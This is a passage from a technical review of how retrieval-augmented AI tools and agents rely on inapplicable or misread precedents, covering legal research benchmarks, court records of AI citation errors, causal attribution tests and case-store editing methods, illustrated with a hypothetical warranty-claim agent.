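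| Westlaw | Alaska's Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional harm without physical injury | *Chizmar v. Mackie*, in which that court reversed a trial court's ruling to this effect |
| Westlaw | Handing over collateral counts as returning part of a fraudulent loan | *Robers v. United States*, which held the opposite |

A lawyer who opened any of these sources could find the mistake, because the tool had misread a relevant document. An inapplicable case is harder to catch because its text may support the answer. When the researchers asked about a deadline under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described and cited a case about deadlines in the tax court. A reader would have to know that a different statute governs the question to reject that case.

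The text of an overruled case also doesn't show that a later court overruled it. Westlaw marks such cases with a red flag, but its AI tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. One answer included an exception from a Missouri appeals decision that the state's Supreme Court had overruled on that point. The appeals decision appeared only in the search results below the answer. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its text first, then added citations and left out any flagged case. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the citations also kept readers from seeing the warning.

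The researchers chose difficult questions and did not intend their figures to represent everyday use. The products also changed during the study, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterward, so the rates describe tools from the spring of 2024.

### Newer evaluations

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two companies' newer features for surveying the laws of all fifty US states. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and compared the answers with tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling each year. Westlaw's tool was right 58 per cent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 per cent.

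Lexis+ AI found 29 per cent of the laws in the tables. Westlaw's tool found 91 per cent, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. One question was whether state law allows the state to recover overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. Alaska has no such law, but Westlaw's tool answered yes and cited unrelated sections of the state's code.

These scores can't be compared with the 2024 rates because the task was different. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, which forced the researchers to cut most of the context. The Labor Department's tables were also incomplete. STARA, a research system that some of the same researchers helped develop, scored 83 per cent at first. When the researchers examined its apparent mistakes, they found that the government lawyers had missed real provisions, including self-employment programmes in five states, and STARA's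 score rose to 92 per cent. They did not recheck the commercial tools' answers this way, so those scores might also rise against a complete list.

Unemployment offices apply these rules to individual claims, so this audit is relevant to public administration as well as legal research. But it tests whether a tool can state the law, not whether an agent decides a claimant's case correctly.

A more favourable evaluation, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), tested ChatGPT, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. All four products scored higher than the lawyers and, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), within four points of one another. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that the products had trouble with questions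 involving several jurisdictions, where it is easy to cite a real case from the wrong one. The comparison did not include Lexis or Westlaw.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of this research, finds that evaluations appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each evaluation measures a different task. This makes it hard to tell whether reliance on inapplicable authority has become rarer since 2024.

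### Invented cases and real ones in court

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the scholar Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI had invented or distorted. The list had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it had 2,203 by 19 October, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 (42 per cent), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

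That figure counts court matters with at least one such citation, and many of them also involve fabricated cases. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists seven misrepresented cases as well as ten fabricated ones, though it is usually remembered for the precedents that ChatGPT made up. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a 2025 Colorado case in which the lawyers had used Westlaw's AI and several general chatbots, Charlotin counts five misrepresented cases and four fabricated ones. A German entry from November 2025 records one misrepresented case and no fabricated ones.

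A brief in *United States v. Farris* (2026), decided by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, misrepresented one precedent and relied on another that did not apply. Westlaw's CoCounsel drafted the brief for a court-appointed lawyer who was challenging an increase in his client's sentence for leading a drug operation. The brief said that the court had reversed similar increases in two earlier cases, both of them real. In the first, the court had upheld the increase. In the second, it had set the increase aside, but over a method of counting that had no bearing on this appeal, and the defendant had admitted to being a supervisor.

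The brief misread the first case, and the second would have been a poor precedent even if the brief had described it accurately. The court held that citing genuine authorities did not excuse the lawyer. It removed him from the appeal, denied him payment for it and referred the matter for possible discipline.

Existing categories don't separate these two errors well. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes four labels that Lexis plans to attach to suspect citations: an invented citation, an invented name on a real citation, an invented quotation from a real case, and an invented holding attributed to a real case. The fourth label would fit the first *Farris* precedent, but none would cover a real case that a brief describes correctly and applies to the wrong facts. The 933 matters therefore probably contain many misreadings and only some inapplicable precedents.

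The records are also weak evidence about retrieval. Afane and colleagues note that the incidents reported by the time of their study came largely from consumer chatbots, not legal research platforms. A chatbot without a legal database can misstate a real case from memory. *Farris* and *Mercante v. Tarzia*, an October 2026 case that Demir cites, show that errors from specialist tools also reach court. In *Mercante*, the person who wrote the filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

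Research on invented citations can miss real cases cited for the wrong point. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The hallucinated share fell from around 25 per cent in early models to 1.23 per cent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1. They counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or its name and reference didn't match. Real cases cited for the wrong point counted as correct, so the true error rate must be at least as high.

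### Choosing precedents from a list

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark based on Korean court decisions, tests models on four judicial tasks, one of which is identifying relevant precedents. In that task, the model reads the facts of a case and a proposed list of relevant precedents, then answers whether the list is right. Correct lists contain the precedents the court cited. Incorrect lists include an unrelated or invented case, or omit a relevant one. Three Korean attorneys reviewed the items.

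This was the hardest of the four tasks for the 13 models tested, most of which were small. Their average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, was 0.534 for precedents and 0.699 for summaries of judgments. On questions designed to test for missing precedents, the average was 0.293. The models answered 33.2 per cent of these questions correctly, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 76.0 per cent. This is most likely because they accepted incomplete lists.

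Some of these errors come from a tendency to agree. One model answered yes to every question in the benchmark, and another to 97 per cent of them. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, said yes about half the time, so agreement can't explain its errors, but it still got only about 58 per cent of the omission questions right across the four tasks. The models could write no more than 64 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. Many of the wrong cases were unrelated to the facts rather than near misses, so the benchmark is better evidence about missing precedents than about misleading ones.

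Demir's experiment tested whether models notice when the right holding is missing. Each question gave a passage from a US court opinion that cited another case, with that case's holding removed, and asked the model to pick the right holding from a list or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Six ordinary language models picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86 per cent of these questions. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them picked a wrong holding in 30 per cent of the same questions, but it also wrongly answered "none of these" in 26 per cent of the questions that did include the right holding. The ordinary models ran with little or no reasoning, so they might do better if allowed to reason for longer.

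An agent that makes both errors will cite a similar case when the right one is missing and fail to detect that it is missing. A reviewer who reads only the cited cases won't notice the omission either.

### Who opens the source

The usual safeguard is a person who checks the answer. Magesh and colleagues explain that, for a legal research tool, this means opening and reading each reference, judging its authority and comparing it with the claim it supposedly supports. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and each extra proposition added to the time needed for checking. If an answer has ten citations and each takes fifteen minutes to check, the work takes two and a half hours, which may be more time than the tool saved.

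Some users do read the cases. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" attributed to them. The defender gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might reply that the courts are split and cite a case for one side, but the case doesn't say that. Other participants found misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

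Many others don't check. Liu and colleagues found lawyers who told courts they hadn't had time to. The lawyer in *Farris* spent six hours adding to the AI's draft and still missed three invented quotations. Working on a document for hours therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has opened its sources. People without a lawyer often can't open them, because they don't subscribe to a commercial legal database.

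Opposing lawyers can catch citation errors that the filer missed, but they miss some too. The ABA Journal reports that a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations, which were to nonexistent cases. Searching for a case by name exposes an invented one within minutes, and a lawyer who skips that search is unlikely to read a real case closely enough to see that it doesn't apply.

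These accounts come from people who caught an error or got into trouble for missing one. They can't show how often reviewers open a source, or whether a citation makes a wrong answer more convincing. Measuring this requires an experiment that shows reviewers the same wrong answer with and without citations and records which sources they open. For near-miss precedents, the experiment would also have to record whether reviewers noticed the important difference between the precedent and the current case.

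### Errors that nobody reports

The UNC Law Library's article notes that court records show only the times someone was caught and the court reported it. Filings are usually caught because of something visible. In *Farris*, the first clue was the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", and the next was quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. The judges would have had much less reason to look closely at a brief that relied on the same irrelevant precedent but had a sensible file name and no quotations.

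This distorts the ratio of the two kinds of error as well as the total. Suppose that AI-drafted filings contain equal numbers of invented and inapplicable cases, and that courts and opponents catch 80 per cent of the invented ones but 20 per cent of the inapplicable ones. The records would then show four invented cases for every inapplicable one.

The counts are therefore lower bounds on how many filings contain such errors. They are less reliable as a measure of how many errors AI has caused, because Charlotin includes some decisions in which a party's use of AI was alleged but never confirmed, and a checking program built by Liu and colleagues found citation errors in briefs written before language models were available. More people may be using the tools and more judges may be looking for errors, so the rapid growth in 2026 does not show that the tools have become worse.

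A company's own decisions get less scrutiny than a court filing. Customers have no reason to report it when the agent wrongly pays them for a cracked screen. They can complain if the agent wrongly refuses a claim, but they probably can't see the past claims it relied on. A supervisor who reviews the refusal will find three real cases with the same outcome, and may well uphold it.

The agent's logs don't fill this gap. They can record the query, the retrieved cases and the reason given, but usually not the case the retriever should have found, because the system never identified it. Even the legal researchers, who had the list of retrieved documents, couldn't say whether Lexis+ AI's tax-court error arose in the search or in the model's reading of the results. An operator who wants an error rate has to draw a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody questioned, and pay someone to search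 the store again for each one.

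## Finding out whether a retrieved case caused a wrong decision

A reviewer who searches the store again can show that a decision was wrong and that the cited cases didn't apply. That doesn't prove the cases caused the error, because the agent might have made the same decision without them. The repair depends on the cause, since better retrieval won't help an agent that misreads its own policy.

### Scores that a wrong decision can pass

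Operators usually monitor these systems with automatic scores, and the cracked-screen decision can do well on all of the common ones.

| Score | What it measures | Cracked-screen decision |
|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | Share of retrieved cases on the topic of the request | 3 of 3 concern screens cracked in a fall |
| Groundedness | Share of the answer's statements that the retrieved text supports | The company did pay all three claims |
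| Citation accuracy | Share of citations that exist and support the statement attached to them | 3 of 3 |

Context relevance compares the request with the cases, and the other two scores compare the cases with the answer. None of the three scores measures whether the cases justify the decision.

Average accuracy can also hide the error. In the earlier calculation, one in ten customers with a cracked screen had no cover, and the retriever ignored cover. Of 1,000 such claims, the agent decides 730 itself and gets 89.9 per cent of them right. But 73 of those 730 claims come from customers without cover, and the agent gets almost all of them wrong.

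A citation check also can't show whether the model used the source it cites. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, call a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced the claim. To tell these apart, they replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false fact, and had answered from memory if it kept the original.

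Across six open models, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the answers the researchers could classify came from the model's memory. In the four largest models, 89 to 100 per cent of these answers still carried a citation. An automatic checker trained to judge whether one text supports another did no better than chance at identifying them. For one model, it gave the answers from memory higher support scores on average, even though the researchers had removed the stated fact from every passage.

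The seller's agent probably did use the three past claims, so its citations may be both correct and faithful even though the claims don't apply.

### What relevance labels leave out

Retrieval has its own scores. Let R be the set of relevant cases in the store and T the set of k cases that the retriever returns. Then

Precision at k = |R ∩ T| / k

Recall at k = |R ∩ T| / |R|

Precision is the share of returned cases that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant cases that the retriever returned. Both depend on how annotators choose R, the set of relevant cases. Suppose the seller's store holds 400 cracked-screen claims, 40 of them from customers without cover. A new claim comes from a customer without cover, and the retriever returns three cracked-screen claims from customers with cover. If annotators count every cracked-screen claim as relevant, precision at 3 is 1. If they count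 only the 40 that match the new claim on cover, precision and recall are both 0.

Annotators have to judge relevance for each pair of past and new claims, because the same past claim can apply to one customer and not to the next. They also need to know the policy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly reports that judging relevance in software takes people who understand both the task and the code, and that a later change to the code can make their labels wrong. A change in the warranty terms could also make the seller's labels wrong.

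Relevance labels based on topic can differ greatly from labels based on usefulness. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge whether passages that annotators had marked relevant in three public test collections contained enough evidence for an answer. GPT-4.1 found enough in 63.4 per cent of the passages in one collection, 43.4 per cent in another and 18.6 per cent in the third.

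Labels can also miss good results. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) reports a test on conversations in which annotators had mostly labelled passages returned by one retriever. Stronger retrievers found useful passages that the annotators had never seen, and these counted as misses. The rate of these false misses rose from 23 per cent to between 38 and 40 per cent as the retrievers improved. A seller that labelled only the claims its current retriever returns could underrate a new retriever that finds applicable claims the current one missed.

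### Running the decision again without its cases

To test for cause, an investigator has to change the agent's input and run the agent again. The simplest test removes all the retrieved cases and keeps the request, the policy and the instructions the same. If the agent now denies the claim, the cases probably changed its decision.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats rerunning without an item as the reference standard for measuring that item's influence. The method assumes that removing the item doesn't change the task. A user's stray suggestion is easy to remove, but the output of a tool in the middle of an agent's work is harder to remove because later steps depend on it. The seller's agent has only its procedure and the past claims, so it can't decide without the claims. The investigator would have to give it the written policy before rerunning it without them.

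This test takes one extra run, not counting repeats. It doesn't identify which case mattered. A changed decision isn't necessarily a fault, since an applicable precedent ought to change decisions too, so someone still has to judge whether the cases applied.

Removing one case at a time looks more precise. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for the influence of document d on claim c:

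CAS(d, c) = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed)

In its example, a compliance assistant cites a paragraph for a ruling, and the citation passes only if removing the paragraph changes the ruling. The cracked-screen decision shows the weakness of this test. If the investigator removes any one of the three past claims, the other two still agree and the agent still approves, so each claim scores zero even though together they produced the payment. The investigator must also stop the retriever from replacing the removed claim with a fourth, which would probably be another approval.

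Testing every combination solves this but soon takes a lot of computation. Three cases have 8 possible combinations, and the 15 cases that Chen and Zhang retrieved for each decision have 32,768. ContextCite, an attribution tool, samples random combinations and fits a simple model to estimate what each item contributes. According to *Tokengeist* (2026), it needs 64 passes through the whole conversation for each output it explains.

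*The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) describes a cheaper measure that doesn't generate a new answer. It takes the answer y that the model already wrote from the context C and computes how much less likely each of its tokens becomes, on average, without document d:

a(d) = (1/|y|) · [log p(y | C) − log p(y | C without d)]

This needs one pass per document and access to the model's probabilities. Documents keep their original numbers so that renumbered citations don't affect the result. But the measure depends on the agent's wording as well as its decision. If the agent wrote that it was following "past claims 1, 2 and 3", that sentence becomes much less likely once claim 2 is missing, even if the agent would still approve.

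Abbas and colleagues tested one-at-a-time removal against their own labels for whether an answer used the passages or came from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the two kinds of answer, the method scored only 0.54 to 0.67 across the six models.

### Changing a label or a fact

An investigator can also edit the retrieved cases instead of removing them. Reversing their labels shows whether the model copies outcomes, as Yao and colleagues found with DeepSeek. When a precedent doesn't apply, editing the feature that should decide the case is more useful.

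The seller could run the cracked-screen claim again, changing only whether the new customer has accident cover, so that now they do. If the agent approves both versions equally often, it is ignoring cover. The seller could also leave the new claim unchanged and edit the past ones so that those customers had no cover either. The past approvals would then be real precedents for the new claim. An agent that checks whether precedents apply should follow them more readily than before, while one that matches on surface details will treat them as it did before.

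Each edit takes one run and the time of someone who can write it. The method's main weakness is that it tests only the features someone thought to change. A seller that had never noticed the role of accident cover would edit the place of the fall or the age of the phone and find nothing.

The edits can also distort the result. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the apparent number of answers from memory. One model's rate of such answers was 4.6 per cent when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3 per cent when it was more than a century off. A capable model may also notice the edit. The largest one they tested reported the false fact, gave the true one and objected to the source in 140 cases, about a quarter of the total. An edit to the cover field of a claim sheet would need matching edits to the premium and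 the clerk's notes, or the agent might react to the contradiction instead.

### Comparing two runs step by step

When an agent takes dozens of actions, a changed outcome doesn't show which action a past case affected. To find the step, Lee and colleagues used a model as a judge to compare failed and successful runs in the WikiTrace experiments. They told the judge to blame memory only if the agent's reasoning named or closely paraphrased a stored item, or if its actions followed steps from the item and departed from the other run at that point. An item on the same topic was not enough. The judge also had to quote its evidence word for word, and a program rejected any verdict containing a quotation that wasn't in the files. This prevents invented evidence, though the judge can still misinterpret a real quotation.

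For *MemDev-Bench*, Chen and colleagues read the failed runs on 76 programming tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. They attributed 115 failures to memory because it had visibly shaped the wrong decision or edit. The most common fault was applying an earlier solution to the wrong component or stage, often after the agent had found the right files. Failures from assumptions that didn't fit the new task were most frequent when the history contained only related tasks.

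This comparison requires a second complete run and a careful reader, and it misses any influence that leaves no trace. In the hot-water example, none of the printed reasons mentioned a past case, so a judge using Lee and colleagues' standard would probably have found no link to memory. The cause may also lie outside both runs. *MemTrace* (2026) points out that in an agent with lasting memory, a failure can begin with something stored many sessions earlier. It therefore traces the stored record back through every update instead of examining only the failed run.

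### How many runs are enough

All of these tests compare one run with another, and a model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose an agent approves a borderline claim half the time, with or without the retrieved cases. An investigator finds a wrong approval and reruns the claim once without the cases. Half the time the agent will deny the claim, and the investigator will blame cases that had no effect.

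Running each version ten times makes this mistake much less likely. If the cases have no effect, the runs with them will produce at least five more approvals than the runs without them only 2.1 per cent of the time. The original wrong approval shouldn't count among the ten, because it prompted the investigation.

Ten runs can still miss a real effect. If the cases raise the chance of approval from 30 to 80 per cent, the gap will reach five approvals in only 62 per cent of investigations. Investigating a single claim also takes 50 runs: ten with all three cases, ten with none, and ten with each case removed in turn. This is practical for a large payment or a random sample of decisions, but not for every decision.

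### Tracing planted errors to their source

These methods are hard to evaluate on real failures, because nobody knows the true cause. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors with known sources in an assistant that uses records of past conversations and pictures to answer later questions. The assistant works in four stages: writing records, updating them, retrieving them for a question, and answering. In one example, a record describes a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user asks for pictures of frangipani, the assistant returns the wallflower photo and cites the record.

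The researchers started with questions that the assistant answered correctly and introduced one error at a time. For each edited record, they also ran a control that reordered its sentences without changing any facts.

| Planted error | Tests | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record omits the needed fact | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| Record states a false version of the fact | 133 | 45% | 2% |
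| Retriever misses the right record | 289 | 45% | No control |
| Retriever adds similar but unhelpful records | 320 | 8% | 8% |

The controls and repeats were necessary because 55 of the 267 answers that became wrong, across all the kinds of planted error, had changed by chance or also changed under the control.

The assistant then tried to diagnose its own failures by listing the facts that the question required and checking whether the retrieved records stated them. If they didn't, it searched lower-ranked records, then earlier versions of the records. If it still didn't find the facts, it attributed the failure to the writing stage. If its new answer was still wrong, the researchers told it so and it tried again, for up to five rounds. Over 247 failures, it named the right stage at some point in 67 per cent and reached the right answer in 62 per cent. An earlier version, which read the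 whole log at once and then named a stage, chose the answering stage 74 per cent of the time, and its repairs worked no better than answering again more carefully.

Distorted records were hard to find. Before it received any feedback, the assistant detected no problem in two thirds of them. Once it knew that the answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the answering stage, because the cited record appeared to support the answer. Comparing a distorted record with the original conversation will show that the record is false, but an inapplicable precedent would pass the same check, since the original claim files would confirm all three payments.

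The procedure also depends on the assistant listing the right facts. In 81 per cent of failures on questions that asked for a total over several conversations, the assistant listed the total itself as the missing fact instead of the separate items it needed. An agent that omitted accident cover from the facts a claim requires would confirm everything on its list and report no error.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to irrelevant precedents, and it shows no effect. The researchers took the two most similar records from below the retriever's cutoff and moved them to the top of the results. In the control, they moved up the two least similar ones. The assistant failed 8 per cent of the time in both versions, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference was plus or minus 4 points.

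This is good evidence that closely related records aren't always harmful, but the design made harm unlikely. The right record stayed in the context throughout, and in the *MisleadQA* experiments, true passages about the wrong case also did almost no harm when the correct passage was present. The added records were also relatively weak distractors, because the most similar ones had already made the cutoff. The seller's agent, by contrast, has no applicable claim in its context, and every claim there supports the same wrong outcome. To test that situation, researchers would have to add the near misses and remove the applicable record.

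### When the wrong rule works almost as well

In *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested whether low recall, meaning that the retriever rarely finds the right rule, leads to bad decisions. They used airline customer-service conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers under a written policy. Just before the agent acted, a small trained model, Qwen2.5-3B, classified the proposed action as one to allow, verify or refuse.

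The researchers trained the classifier with the rule that governed each situation. In the test, they changed only the rule they gave it. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three decisions.

| Rule shown to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The governing rule | 0.60 |
| The retriever's first result | 0.58 |
| A random other rule | 0.32 |
| None | 0.21 |

The retriever ranked the governing rule first in only 7 per cent of situations, so it would have looked useless if judged by recall. Yet its results helped the classifier nearly as much as the rule itself did.

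The near-tie is uncertain. The test had 85 situations from 15 tasks, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.23 to +0.21, so the retrieved rules could be considerably worse. The gap widened to about 0.15 when the researchers trained the classifier much less or much more. Some of the answers treated as correct may also be wrong, because they come from the benchmark. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* removes tasks from the original airline set partly because some answer keys contradicted the policy.

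It is also unclear why the retrieved rules helped. In 79 of the 85 situations, the first result wasn't the governing rule, and an annotator judged it inapplicable in 59 of those 79. The retrieved rules were no closer in meaning to the governing rule than random rules were, but they were much closer to the customer's request and about twice as long. They may have helped by repeating useful details of the situation. If so, the classifier sometimes reached the right decision with a rule that didn't justify it.

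A past case carries more risk than these rules do, because it comes with a decision that the model can copy. But the experiment shows that recall can be a poor guide to the quality of decisions, as perfect precision was for the cracked-screen claim. Retrieval should be scored by its effect on decisions. An operator can take a sample of requests, have people determine the right decisions from the policy, and run the agent with and without retrieval. The operator can then count the decisions that retrieval corrects separately from those it makes wrong, as Lee and colleagues did with Gain and Regression.

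In *MemDev-Bench*, the agent solved 94.0 per cent of one set of tasks without memory and an average of 93.5 per cent with memory that included unrelated history. Memory was associated with new failures in 3.7 per cent of comparisons and new successes in 3.2 per cent, so the two nearly cancelled out in the overall success rate.

People have to supply the right answers, because automatic judges can give conflicting results on whether retrieval helped. When Ghosh and colleagues filtered out passages without useful evidence, human annotators confirmed that the remaining evidence was better. The answers scored better when one model graded them, but essentially no better when another did. People can mark an approval or a denial more easily than a written answer, provided they haven't seen the retrieved cases.

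### Predicting whether retrieval will help

Running every request twice is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the benefit. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, defined the gain from retrieval as

Gain = log [(Q_with + ε) / (Q_without + ε)]

where Q measures how close an answer is to the reference answer, with or without retrieval, and ε is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. On one of their three sets of questions, retrieval made more than 30 per cent of the answers worse. They then measured how well different kinds of information predicted the gain for two models of 8 and 10 billion parameters.

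| Information used by the predictor | Correlation with the actual gain |
|---|---|
| Question only | About 0 to 0.1 |
| Retriever's scores | About 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Text of the question and passages | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| Model's internal state before it answers | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Both answers, with and without retrieval, plus the passages | 0.45 to 0.89 |

The retriever's scores predicted little, which fits the argument that a high similarity score doesn't make a case applicable. Groundedness wasn't reliable either. The researchers measured how much better the passages supported the answer written with retrieval than the one written without it, and this difference correlated with the gain at 0.08 to 0.49. The best predictor needed both answers, so the model still had to run twice. It also needed 24,000 training questions with known answers, more than most claims departments could supply.

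A designer may only need to know whether a particular retriever is worth using at all. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCast*, forecast this from a small test of the model. They measure how its score changes when all the evidence is supportive (G₊) and when all of it is misleading (G₋). They then estimate ρ, the share of each retriever's results that are supportive, and calculate the expected benefit:

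Δ = ρ · G₊ + (1 − ρ) · G₋

Each retriever's results need checking, but the model doesn't have to answer the questions again for each retriever. On one set of questions, the forecasts gave the right verdict on all 14 retrieval set-ups using 96 model answers, whereas testing each set-up directly would have taken 480. Across ten set-ups from several tasks, including some that retrieved past cases, the forecasts gave nine right verdicts and wrongly rejected one set-up that would have helped. In one of those nine, the retriever separated relevant from irrelevant material well, but the forecast correctly predicted no dependable benefit.

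The simple formula assumes that the effect of mixed evidence is proportional to the mix, which isn't true of an agent that acts only when three cases agree. The misleading examples in the test must also resemble the retriever's real mistakes. If a designer used unrelated cases for G₋ but the retriever returned near misses, the forecast would probably be too optimistic.

Suppose applicable precedents raise the accuracy of the seller's agent by 5 points and near misses lower it by 20. Retrieval then helps only if more than 80 per cent of the retrieved cases apply. For customers with accident cover, 90 per cent apply, so the forecast is a gain of 2.5 points. For customers without cover, only 10 per cent apply, and the forecast is a loss of 17.5 points. The average over all customers is a gain of half a point, so a seller that looked only at the average would turn retrieval on. *EviCast* can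 calculate the forecast for each group separately, but the seller would have to know to group customers by accident cover.

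## Checks before the agent acts, and how they performed in trials

A designer can also add checks that run before the agent acts. Some change the store, some filter what the retriever returns, and others test whether the evidence is good enough to support a decision. Researchers have mostly tried these checks on games, apps and trivia questions rather than on precedents, so we can use the cracked-screen claim to consider whether each one would stop the agent from relying on an inapplicable case.

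### Removing cases that disagree with their neighbours

Case-base editing, the oldest of these checks, deletes stored cases that might mislead. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) describes a rule that Wilson published in 1972. A program marks each case whose outcome differs from the majority outcome of its k nearest neighbors, then deletes all the marked cases. Unlike history-based deletion, this rule doesn't require a record of how the agent performed.

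Wilson's rule targets wrong labels. If the distance measure gives enough weight to accident cover, a clerk's mistaken approval of a customer without cover will be surrounded by denials, and the program will delete it. But *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) points out that a genuine exception can also look mislabelled. The rule tends to keep typical cases and remove those near the border between two outcomes, which is where a near miss and its applicable counterpart would be.

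In the seller's store, the program can delete nearly all the precedents that apply to customers without cover. Suppose again that one in ten cracked-screen claims came from a customer without cover, that every label is correct, and that the distance ignores cover. With k set to three, the value Wilson used, 97.2 per cent of denials have at least two approvals among their three nearest neighbours, so the program deletes them. It deletes only 2.8 per cent of the approvals. Denials fall from 10 per cent of the store to about 0.3 per cent, and the agent then wrongly approves 99.0 per cent of claims from customers without cover, up from 72.9 per cent.

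Other editing methods have the opposite weakness. According to *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020), methods that try to preserve a store's competence remove redundant cases from the middle of a group and tend to keep exceptions. They would probably keep both the seller's denials and the clerk's mistake, because a program that uses only labels and distances can't reliably tell a correct exception from an error.

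### Recording when a case applies

A store can also record the conditions under which a case applies. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STRATA*, did this for an agent's memory of past tasks. Each stored procedure has a short statement of when to use it and tags for the application, operation and object involved. The retriever scores a procedure against a new task as

s = 0.40·C + 0.25·A + 0.30·T + 0.05·W

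where C is the similarity of the task to the procedure's content, A is its similarity to the statement of when to use it, T is the number of shared tags divided by the number of distinct tags on either side, and W measures shared words. If no procedure scores at least 0.35, the agent works without memory.

With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the average score over five sets of tasks was 75.3. It fell to 72.8 without the statements and to 60.9 without the tags. Retrieval by content alone scored 59.3, so the tags accounted for most of the improvement.

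Suppose the seller tags each claim with the damage, the cause and whether the customer had cover. The new claim and a past approval then share two of four distinct tags, so T is 0.5 and the approval scores at most 0.85. A denied claim from a customer without cover can score 1, so the retriever would tend to rank applicable denials first if the store held any. Otherwise, the three approvals would still easily clear the minimum of 0.35.

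To catch the error in that situation, the check must apply the condition as a rule instead of counting it as part of a score. If each past approval carries the condition "customer bought accident cover", a program can exclude that approval whenever the new customer did not buy it. This excludes all three past claims, and the agent passes the new one to a person. The method resembles the factor-based test of precedent, and it depends on the conditions being complete. STRATA has a language model write them, and in the experiments by Garg and colleagues, models often left out such conditions when they summarised a text.

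### Linking opposed cases

Tags lower the score of a misleading procedure but don't always keep it out of the results, so STRATA also links procedures for opposite operations, such as heating and cooling or creating and deleting. When the retriever returns one, STRATA adds the other with a warning not to confuse them.

In a set of ScienceWorld tasks about finding something living, a different memory system, Hermes, retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, and the agent followed it step by step. The agent scored −100 with one DeepSeek model and −80 with another, although an agent without memory solved the task.

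The researchers then tested STRATA with and without the links.

| Tasks | No links | Links placed by hand | Links placed by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (science games) | 78.7 | 89.8 | 96.7 |
| ALFWorld (household games) | 89.5 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| WebArena (websites) | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.6 |

The ScienceWorld gain is measured against STRATA without links, not against Hermes's −100. That version did no better than an agent with no memory, which scored 80.6. The size of the gain is uncertain because the set has only 23 tasks and scores varied widely between runs. The pattern across environments is more persuasive, since the links helped most in the games, where opposite operations are common, and very little on websites, where such operations are rare.

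Zhu and colleagues supplied the pairs of opposite operations, and the program only found stored procedures that matched them. For the rule to work, the model also has to act on the warning.

The seller could add "cover" and "no cover" as a linked pair. Each retrieved approval would then bring a denial with it, so the cases would no longer agree and the agent would pass the cracked-screen claim to a person. It would also pass on claims from every customer who had bought cover, because those claims would retrieve the same opposed pairs. To benefit from the links without referring every claim, the agent would have to compare the customer's cover with the cases in each pair instead of counting outcomes.

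### Keeping the runs and discarding the lessons

Deleting a bad lesson from an agent's memory doesn't change the runs in which the agent followed it, so the agent may draw the same lesson from them again. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) propose Anti-Persistence, a design that stores complete runs and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar runs, writes guidance if that seems worthwhile, and discards the guidance afterwards. WikiTrace, by contrast, keeps the lessons and links them to their source runs.

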